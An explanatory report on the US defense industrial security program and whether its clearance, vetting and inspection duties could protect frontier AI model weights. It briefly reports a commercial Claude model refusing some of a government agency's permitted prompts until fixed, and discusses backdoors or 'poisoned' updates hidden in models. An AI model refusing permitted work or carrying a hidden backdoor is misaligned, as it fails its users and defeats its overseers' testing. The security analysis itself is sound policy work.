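# The US defense industrial security program as a model for frontier AI developers

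## How private companies come to hold US government secrets

US government agencies share classified information with private companies through the National Industrial Security Program (NISP). A company in the program can design a secret weapon or run an intelligence database with its own staff, often in its own offices. In exchange, it accepts government vetting of its managers, government inspections and limits on foreign ownership. More than 10,000 companies hold clearances on those terms, according to *America's Gatekeeper*, by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). DCSA is the part of the Defense Department that clears, inspects and advises most of them.

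People who work on AI policy disagree about whether frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, should be subject to something like the program. They most want to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The program's designers meant it to protect secrets that the government owns and lends to companies, and much of the disagreement stems from that difference.

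### Classified information and clearances

Classified information is information that the government has formally designated as needing protection from disclosure in the interest of national security. Its three levels are defined by the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage. These definitions come from the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the regulation that companies in the program must follow. It is codified at 32 CFR Part 117 and usually called "the NISPOM rule".

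A personnel clearance is a finding that an individual is eligible, on security grounds, to see information classified up to a given level. Before seeing any of it, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that whoever holds the information has judged that the person needs it for specific government work.

A facility clearance is the same kind of finding about a company. Despite the name, the government is judging a legal entity (its owners, managers and record) more than a building, and the rule's formal term is "entity eligibility determination". A company that has a facility clearance is called a cleared contractor. Both the person and the company must be cleared, so an engineer who held a Top Secret clearance in an earlier job still cannot see secrets as an employee of an uncleared company.

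### From the Cold War to a federal regulation

Companies held military secrets long before the program existed, and some lost them. Michael Thomas directs the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that oversees the classification system. He described one such loss when he opened a March 2026 meeting of the program's advisory committee, according to ISOO's *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026). In the 1940s Emerson Radio was a consumer business that made household radios, but it also held one very sensitive contract, to manufacture the proximity fuse, which sets off a shell or missile near its target without a direct hit. Julius Rosenberg, an inspector for the Army's Signal Corps, stole the design there and gave it to a Soviet handler. According to Thomas, the stolen technology later helped a Soviet missile bring down an American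 U-2 spy plane in May 1960.

President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10501 of 1953 set rules for protecting defense information across the government, and Executive Order 10865 of 1960 covered classified information in industry. The later order is still among the legal bases of the NISPOM rule. It also requires the government to offer contractor employees a proper hearing before it makes a final decision to deny or revoke a clearance. Perry Russell-Hunter, whose office runs those hearings, told the committee's March 2026 meeting that industry had had such protections for 65 years, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

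For decades, various agencies ran their own industrial security programs. Executive Order 12829, which originated under President George H. W. Bush, replaced these with a single program in 1993. The motive was partly economic: the order's aims included making procedures uniform and removing duplicate requirements, and the current rule still describes redundant or unnecessary requirements as a harm to US economic and technological interests. An agency must not repeat work another agency has already done to clear a company, and companies can complain to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) if this happens.

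In the resulting structure, ISOO oversees policy, and the Secretary of Defense issues the manual and acts as executive agent. Five bodies keep security authority over their own contractors and information: the Defense Department (which the current administration calls the Department of War), the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. According to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress, DCSA serves the Defense Department and 35 other agencies and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts. The Defense Department created DCSA in 2019 by merging its older industrial security service with two organizations that investigated and adjudicated personnel clearances.

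The manual became a federal regulation at about the same time. The Defense Department published the rule in December 2020, it took effect on February 24, 2021, and contractors had six months to comply with most of it. Another revision may follow. At the March 2026 meeting, industry representatives announced an effort called "NISP 2.0", which begins with an AI-assisted review of the whole program, and promised recommendations within about four months.

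### One company's path to a clearance

Suppose an intelligence agency wants a frontier developer that has never done classified work to adapt a model for searching classified files. Under section 117.9(a)(10) of the rule (current text in the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*), no company may apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the developer. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage if the developer needs access to classified information to take part. DCSA will consider a company only once that need has been established, according to the lawyer David Fletcher's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*.

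An AI developer that wanted the government to vet its researchers or inspect its defenses, simply because it feared foreign spies, could not get either by volunteering for the program. A government agency, or a cleared company working for the government, must first want classified work from it. A company that obtains a clearance may not use it in advertising.

Once the developer has a sponsor, DCSA checks whether it meets the conditions in section 117.9(c). The company must exist under US federal, state, territorial or recognized tribal law and be located in the United States or its territories. It needs a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business, and enough cleared employees to carry out the rule. Its main security officials must hold clearances, and the government must not have barred them from its contracts. The company must not be under so much foreign ownership, control or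 influence (FOCI) that a clearance would be against the national interest. FOCI means a foreign interest's power to steer the company in ways that could expose secrets or harm classified work. As a catch-all, the company must not pose what the agency judges to be an unacceptable risk to national security. Several of these conditions leave officials wide discretion, so a company can meet all the objective ones and still fail.

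The developer files the governance documents required for its business structure, a list of its key management personnel (the owners, directors and executives whom the government identifies as able to influence the company) and Standard Form 328, which discloses foreign interests. According to the ClearedJobs.Net guide *Getting a Facility Clearance*, which cites DCSA's own page, the governance documents and forms are due by day 20 after DCSA's welcome email, and the managers' investigation requests and fingerprints by day 45, counting weekends and holidays. If a subsidiary will do the work, DCSA processes the parent company separately, and a parent that needs a clearance must hold one at least as high as the subsidiary's.

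The developer also signs the Department of Defense Security Agreement, DD Form 441. The *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2015), published by DCSA's predecessor, DSS, lists this among the minimum steps for any company, along with clearing key managers and appointing a security officer. By signing, the company agrees to carry out the program's duties. The government is not licensing the company's products or research, and only companies that want classified work need to sign.

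Three officials then run the program inside the company. All three must normally be US citizens, and each needs a personnel clearance at the same level as the facility clearance.

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility's operations. This person must stay informed about the classified work and cannot hand accountability for it to a subordinate.
- The facility security officer supervises the security measures from day to day.
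- The insider threat program senior official runs a program that collects and reports signs that someone with authorized access may misuse it.

One employee may hold more than one of these posts, which helps small firms. The government decides whether other directors and major owners must also obtain clearances or formally exclude themselves from classified matters. DCSA can grant an interim facility clearance at its discretion while the full investigations are under way.

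At this point the developer may see classified material but not store it, because a facility clearance doesn't include storage authority. The company needs separate approval of its ability to safeguard the material, for instance in approved safes or alarmed rooms. Many cleared companies never seek that approval for a given site because their staff do the classified work on government premises or at another contractor's site. DCSA calls sites without storage approval "non-possessing". The approval process loosened somewhat in January 2026, when companies that follow DCSA's procedures became able to approve their own open storage areas (rooms where classified material can stay outside a safe).

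To run a model on classified files at its own site, an AI developer would also need a computer system that the government has authorized for that work, which is probably the larger hurdle. A DCSA official counted about 4,550 active classified systems in the program in March 2026, according to ISOO minutes. GAO reports 5,500, citing an agency overview; the lower count came after duplicate entries were removed. Under a pilot that Congress created in the 2025 defense authorization act, small defense contractors and universities can do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own.

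The contracting agency establishes what is secret through a contract security classification specification, which in the Defense Department is DD Form 254. It must identify the specific elements of classified information in the contract that need protection. The developer's employees do not make that judgment themselves, but mark any new document that restates or draws on classified material to match its source.

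A company that thinks the agency has classified something wrongly can object in writing. If 60 days pass without a written answer, it asks its security agency for help, and if 120 days pass without a response, it may appeal to an interagency panel. Meanwhile, it must protect the information at the higher of the current and proposed levels. When the contract ends, the company returns the government's material, though it may keep copies for two years unless the agency objects.

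### Duties that continue

A cleared contractor must report to the government adverse information about its cleared employees, including those who have since left, but may not pass on rumor or innuendo. The NISPOM rule cites a 1967 federal appeals decision, *Becker v. Philco*, to show that an employee may not be able to sue the company for defamation over a required report. The company must also report suspicious contacts, changes in ownership or key managers, and material changes in its foreign ties. If classified information may have gone missing, the company must open an inquiry immediately and promptly notify its security agency if the inquiry confirms a loss or a suspected compromise.

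The broadest reporting duty requires the company to write promptly to the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activity "at any of its locations". The paragraph imposing this duty does not limit it to classified information. A cleared developer that suspected a foreign intelligence service of copying its commercial model weights would therefore plausibly have to report it, even though the company owned the weights. This duty would not, however, require the developer to prevent the theft.

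Employees receive a security briefing before they first see classified information and a refresher every 12 months. All cleared staff also take yearly training on insider threats. Anyone who marks documents on the basis of classified sources must retrain at least every two years, or the company suspends their authority to mark them.

The company also inspects itself at least once a year. It writes a formal report on what it found and how it fixed the problems, and keeps it for DCSA to read at the next government review. The senior management official then certifies in writing that the inspection took place, that the other key managers know its results, that the company has taken corrective action and that management fully supports the security program. This makes it harder for a chief executive to deny responsibility for security later.

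### Whose information the duties protect

Almost everything above concerns information that the government owns or controls. Section 117.13, in the eCFR's *Classification*, makes this limit explicit. If a company develops something outside a classified contract and believes it should be secret, the company protects it provisionally and submits it to the interested agency for a decision. The agency can classify the material only if it incorporates classified information the company had already received and is at least partly owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. Nuclear data is an exception, since the Energy Department can classify some privately generated information under the Atomic Energy Act.

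A frontier AI developer could hold a Top Secret facility clearance, pass every inspection, and keep the weights of its main commercial model on ordinary company servers without breaking the rule, so long as it had trained that model on its own account and without classified data. If the developer fine-tuned a copy on classified files for an agency, that copy would seem to meet both conditions. The program would then protect the copy but not the original, even though a foreign government might well prefer to steal the original. Whether the government could classify commercial weights by some other legal route is a separate dispute.

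The number of cleared companies is a poor measure of how well American industry guards its own technology. GAO counts more than 12,500 cleared facilities under DCSA oversight, which is higher than DCSA's count of companies partly because one company can have several cleared sites. At each site, inspectors verify that the company protects the classified material and complies with the rule.

### How a clearance ends

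A facility clearance lasts until the government or the company ends it. The government can also take the milder step of *invalidating* it. The company then may not bid on or receive new classified contracts, but it may continue existing ones if the contracting agency agrees. This gives the company a chance to fix the problem while work continues.

*Revocation* applies to a company that is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, or unable to comply with the rule. *Administrative termination* implies no fault. The government can use it when a company no longer needs access, and the company may also request it. After either, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

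Individuals who disclose secrets can face criminal prosecution, but the program's main leverage over a company is the threat of losing classified business. That threat is severe for a shipbuilder that depends on Navy contracts. It would be weaker for an AI developer that earned most of its revenue from the public and other businesses, and such a developer could also choose to give up its clearance.

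## What frontier AI developers do in classified work

At least one frontier developer already holds a facility clearance, and several developers' models run on secret government networks. The earliest of those models reached the networks through companies that were already doing classified work.

### The partner route

In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a deal with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The two firms ran the secure software platforms and cloud services that hosted Claude for the Defense Department, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). AWS and Google each own at least 10 percent of Anthropic, according to the company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive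 described the company as the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

A partner is attractive because it takes on most of the security burden and already has the clearances, the approved computer systems and the customer. A developer that hands over a finished model and never sees what users type into it has no access to classified information, so the NISPOM rule would seem to give no reason to grant it a clearance. That changes once its own employees attend secret briefings or help users at their desks.

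Agencies also wanted models that behaved differently from the public ones. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through partner platforms. These details come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit described below. The usage policy for the Pentagon's partners allowed work that Anthropic forbids to the public, such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

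### What the Pentagon contracts exchange

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed direct agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. Little was public about the terms until September 2026, when The Intercept published an article based on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

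Under the deals described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies could receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on the department's missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, they agreed to provide their best language models, comment on the department's AI strategy, and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. They also agreed to run tabletop exercises (simulations of real-world scenarios) and forecast the risks of upcoming models. Google was to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. The briefings would take place in both unclassified and classified settings.

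Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the risk forecasts in particular. Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products, and that independent assessors should do that reporting.

A second round of agreements in 2026 put the models directly on classified networks. OpenAI reached its deal on February 27. An amended contract with the same date provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The government completely redacted a section of the contract titled "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents, but this may mean little, because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

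*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of its contract terms. The department may use the models for all lawful purposes. The contract cites existing law and policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI maintains that those standards will bind the department even if the government later loosens them. OpenAI also relies on technical limits. The models run only in the cloud, not on hardware in the field, where they might guide a weapon. OpenAI operates the "safety stack", the software that screens how people use the model, and its cleared engineers and researchers stay involved.

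Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* pointed out that the first version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon restricted the monitoring of Americans' private information but did not mention public information. On March 2 the parties added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought commercially. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use its services.

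xAI also made a deal to run its Grok model on the classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), and Google agreed to bring its tools to classified networks soon afterwards. On May 1 the Pentagon announced that eight companies could deploy AI on its networks for secret and more highly classified data: AWS, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, the startup Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Anthropic was missing from the list.

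### The deployed copy and the company's own weights

The developer trains a model on its own commercial systems, then delivers a copy to the department or to a contractor that serves it, for use on a classified network. The cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic answers questions during the testing but does not supervise it.

Once the copy is in place, Anthropic cannot open it, change it or switch it off, and cannot see what users ask. The copy does not learn or drift over time. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model and deliver it as a complete replacement. The evidence is a sworn declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector work, who is an interested party, but the government did not rebut it, according to the federal district court for the Northern District of California.

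OpenAI keeps more control over its deployment because it runs and updates the software that screens use of the model. How much a developer can see in classified work therefore depends on the contract.

Secrets usually stay outside the model's weights. German describes the common method, retrieval-augmented generation, with the example of an intelligence analyst who covers Iraq and asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system first searches a secure library that holds only documents the analyst may see. It then passes the relevant passages to a commercial model on a secure server, which uses them to write an answer. Many such systems then delete the exchange. The process doesn't change the model's weights, so a different analyst cannot extract the warship count from the model later.

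This arrangement isolates the government's secrets but does very little to protect the model weights. The classified material is the library, the analyst's question and the answer. The guards and locked networks around that material also protect the copy of the weights used with it, but the original remains on the company's commercial systems, where most of the staff who build and run it work. Anthropic adapted Claude Gov for government users, so it differs from the public Claude, but someone who stole the commercial weights would still have a frontier model.

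The program's duties apply to classified material. Even at a company with a facility clearance, a researcher who can copy the most capable unreleased model therefore needs no personnel clearance if the work involves nothing classified.

If a copy of a model is trained on classified files, its weights could reveal those secrets. German mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing such training, which drew immediate criticism. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets so that each analyst knows only some of them, and a single model trained on everything would undo that division.

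### Which developers hold a facility clearance

Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, which DCSA granted after 18 months of vetting. The government did not dispute this in court. Anthropic's March 2026 complaint, reproduced in the post *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, also states that the Defense Department was still maintaining that clearance at the time, along with clearances for individual employees.

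OpenAI's job advertisements describe an industrial security team that runs classified facilities and programs. The *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* has duties that include overseeing secure rooms for sensitive intelligence and turning DD Form 254s, which set out what is secret in a contract, into working procedures. The *Personnel Security Specialist* keeps records in the government's clearance databases, and another post requires expert knowledge of the NISPOM rule. A company would be very unlikely to hire for this work without a facility clearance or a firm expectation of one, but none of the advertisements states that OpenAI has one, or at what level.

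Public sources do not appear to show whether Google or xAI is cleared. Google agreed to take part in classified briefings, which suggests that it or a subsidiary is cleared, since clearing its employees alone would not be enough. The rule against using a clearance in advertising may partly explain the lack of public information.

A facility clearance involves a judgment about a company's owners and managers, unlike some other government approvals that are easy to mistake for one. One is FedRAMP, the government's security authorization for cloud products. Claude received it in June 2025 at the highest level, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, and OpenAI (2026) announced a moderate-level authorization for its commercial products in April 2026. Another is the Pentagon's approval for companies' systems to run on its networks, which was the subject of its May 1 announcement.

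### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is the only developer whose clearance is on record, and also the one that the Pentagon has tried to shut out. The dispute was over what the military could do with Claude and had little to do with how Anthropic protected secrets. It began in the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, an internal Pentagon platform for unclassified work. The department asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and allow "all lawful uses", and soon wanted the same term for every deployment. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

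Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet be trusted with autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Axios reported that talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon stalled over data that is legal to collect, such as location and browsing data bought from brokers. Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid collecting it in bulk, and the Pentagon refused. Pentagon officials said that the military already obeys the law and that no vendor should have a veto over its operations. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

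On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The designation would imply that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that the company was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

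The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. According to *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026), the government had never before designated an American company. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it opposed Anthropic's designation.

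The formal papers, dated March 3, made two designations, each under a different law. The first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the first designation in federal district court in San Francisco and the second in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

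A designation threatened Anthropic far more than losing its Pentagon contract did. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of 2026 revenue if the measures stood. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Withdrawing a facility clearance would have ended only its classified work.

In March, the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the first designation. But in April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the second designation, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

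On August 27, Judge Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also held that the 3252 designation violated the statute, which concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, provided it instead. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin rejected one claim, that the President had exceeded his powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

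The government first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. When evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach a deployed copy, it argued instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" update. Lin found no reason to suspect Anthropic of this, and noted that many other software vendors could do the same. But the worry points to a second weakness in the split between the copy and the original. Each replacement model comes from the company's commercial systems, so a foreign intruder who tampered with training there might get a hidden flaw onto a classified network if the department's tests missed it.

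Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Less than a month later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a risk the 2018 law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority considered it the Secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology.

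The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand, but they are hard to reconcile in spirit. Together, they allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own and its contractors' work on its systems, but the wider ban on federal use and on dealings with military contractors has no force.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, and that the Secretary had skipped the notice Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,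 2026).

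## The case for extending contractor security duties to AI developers

The contractor program covers the copy of a model that runs on a classified network, but leaves the developer to protect the original weights. Several security specialists want the government to help protect those too. They argue that frontier weights are a strategic asset, that foreign intelligence services are already trying to get them, and that no company competing for customers will spend enough to stop a state from stealing them. They add that the government has long experience making private firms guard secrets.

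### Why the weights matter

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and stark version of the argument in "Lock Down the Labs," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He pointed out that a finished model is just a large file, so a thief who copies it gets the benefit of all the money and research behind it. He argued that the leading labs were measuring their security against that of startups when they should have compared it with that of national defense projects.

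The best targets for thieves may be unreleased models, which developers are still testing or keep for their own research. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an early 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, is about these models. A thief could also use distillation to transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller, cheaper one, which could let Chinese companies get around US limits on chip exports.

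The theft of a frontier model could do lasting damage, even though such a model goes out of date within months while a submarine design may stay useful for decades. If the stolen model were good at automating AI research or producing training data, it could also help the thief build the next model.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but he favors more secrecy in advanced AI development. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argued that labs working toward human-level AI are more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs than drug companies, whose regulators mainly want disclosure and a safe product. He therefore objected to a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for mandatory transparency about safety testing, arguing that publishing a safety plan does not prevent espionage.

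### The evidence of spying

In March 2024 federal agents arrested Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google. According to the Justice Department, the indictment accused Ding of moving Google's AI trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. Arnold sees the case as typical of a strategy that catches spies only after they have gained access. The contractor rules on insider threats and suspicious contacts address this kind of case.

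ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the evidence is harder to interpret. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in a conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television. Security footage showed that an engineer without authority to enter the room, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had been near it about six times that month. The company installed a camera, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television. Federal agents arrested the engineer on October 9, and OpenAI said it had no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data.

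The engineer pleaded not guilty on November 6 to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors saw signs of a Saudi connection. They said the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets for the engineer's wife and baby, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. The defense answered that this person was a relative by marriage and that the wife had left over a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the Wall Street Journal.

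On November 24 a judge granted the former OpenAI engineer $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the defense had no basis for assuming the investigation was over, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). The trial is due to begin in January.

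So far, the case is weak evidence of state espionage but better evidence of how exposed a developer can be, because whoever planted the recorder got past the controls on a restricted room. The Cipher Brief mentions another exposure at OpenAI, a 2023 breach of its internal messaging system that revealed details of how its AI systems were designed.

No developer is known to have lost its frontier weights in these incidents. The claim that states could steal them rests mostly on Chinese hackers' breaches of other targets, including Microsoft, the State Department and US telecommunications companies. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission on China that Beijing seems to treat hacking as one of many ways to acquire US technology. It also buys compiled data from vendors and intercepts data in transit around the world.

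Arnold also relied on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which compared the leading labs' security to Swiss cheese. The report described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center, and a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from the power its hardware consumed.

AI developers take the threat seriously. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, while Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice presidents need approval to visit the building where the company's superintelligence lab works. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) takes these details from the Financial Times and also quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. In the filing, Anthropic says that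 people using false identities have applied for jobs at the company and that it expects more of them. It also warns that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

### Why companies might protect too little

The claim that an AI developer will underinvest in security needs an argument, because the developer has strong reason to protect its most valuable property. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by security researcher Sella Nevo for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, offers two arguments for it.

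An AI developer bears only part of the harm from a security failure. If a foreign power hid a backdoor in a model to exploit in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer, so it would have little commercial reason to pay to find the flaw. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a developer that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not will fall behind them.

Nevo cited the companies' safety frameworks at the time as support. Google DeepMind planned only modest security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. By Nevo's reading, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

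Companies' hiring from intelligence agencies complicates this argument, because it suggests that they will spend more on security when the threat becomes plain, even without a legal duty. But turnstiles and investigators cost very little compared with the defenses Nevo has in mind, and outsiders cannot check how well these measures work. The Cipher Brief also argues that a private company would struggle against a state however much it wanted to succeed, because it lacks the government's intelligence, legal powers and resources.

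### The sprint to Security Level 5

Security Level 5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report that Nevo co-wrote for the research institute RAND. The report ranks defenses by the attackers they could withstand. A developer at Level 2 could stop opportunistic professional attackers, but not crime syndicates or its own insiders. Level 5, the highest, is meant to stop the most capable states even when they make the target a priority.

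The RAND report groups the routes such a state could use into nine categories, which include unpatched software, tampered equipment, bribery, blackmail, a spy who applies for a job and an armed break-in. Better network security alone would therefore not be enough to reach Level 5.

Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a national program over two to three years, in five parts.

- **Software.** The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would give developers better methods for auditing their code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would work on rewriting vulnerable software and on mathematical proofs that programs behave as intended.
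- **Hardware.** The government would share anti-tamper technology that it has sometimes kept to itself, and trace where AI hardware comes from and who could interfere with it on the way.
- **Personnel.** CISA and DCSA would design screening for staff with access to sensitive systems. Technical controls would keep any one insider from altering the weights alone, and would limit how fast data can leave.
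- **Facilities.** After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would build small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale secure data centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories.
- **Operations.** Every quarter the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a foreign service might, with undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusions and deception. Intelligence agencies would also share warnings with developers and speed up clearances for key staff.

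Nevo wants the tools ready so that agencies or companies could adopt them quickly once a model became critical to national security, but does not ask the government to impose all this now. Congress could later require the tools, pay for them or leave the choice to the companies. In an emergency, the pilot sites could house a model whose importance became clear only after training.

This program is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government already knows how to protect such things. Nevo judges that no existing facility or security plan would allow full use of a frontier model while defending it against a top state's best effort. A contractor can lock a secret drawing in a safe, but a developer has to keep its weights on working servers to earn money from them. Cleared contractors have also lost secrets to spies. The government's experience is more clearly useful for vetting staff,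 watching for insider threats and inspecting companies. In Nevo's plan, DCSA's only role is to screen staff.

### Calls for compulsory rules

Arnold wants mandatory security requirements, but only for more dangerous systems. The government would leave low-risk models almost alone. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish safety evaluations and keep model weights and new algorithms secret, and the government would enforce that secrecy. Developers of high-risk models would have to use data centers that the government audits and employ staff with federal clearances and continuing security training. A new classification system would make both the high-risk models and the methods for building them state secrets.

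That last step would fill the gap in the existing program, under which the government usually cannot classify something a company developed alone. It would also cover knowledge that a hidden microphone might pick up.

The difficulty is deciding which models are high-risk. Arnold proposed judging them by how well they can make decisions autonomously and plan strategically, whether they keep their goals under attack, and their potential for both civilian and military use. A task force of lab executives, independent scientists and security officials would set the thresholds. But a developer might not learn that its model had crossed a threshold until after training it, and it would have needed the secure data center before then. Arnold stressed that such centers take years to build.

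In September 2025, ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with security clearances, directly compared AI labs to contractors. It described a future in which labs' networks would follow the rules for classified networks, model weights would be protected like weapons designs, and cleared engineers would control access to the most sensitive systems. Continuous vetting, which automatically checks records on cleared people, would help catch insider threats early.

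*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) draws on a different defense practice, in which Pentagon staff work inside contractors' plants and oversee production as it happens. It proposes placing independent examiners inside AI developers in a similar way, though it focuses more on dangerous models than on stolen ones. CNAS (2025), a defense policy think tank, recommended that the government work with industry to raise security requirements for labs and data centers. It also recommended attracting top AI talent from around the world, which would be hard to combine with clearances that normally go only to US citizens.

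In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on the legal site Just Security on November 30, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the federal government must treat AI labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to the companies as a business decision. They address their proposals to the president, who could act faster than Congress but only within existing law.

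### What a developer would have to do

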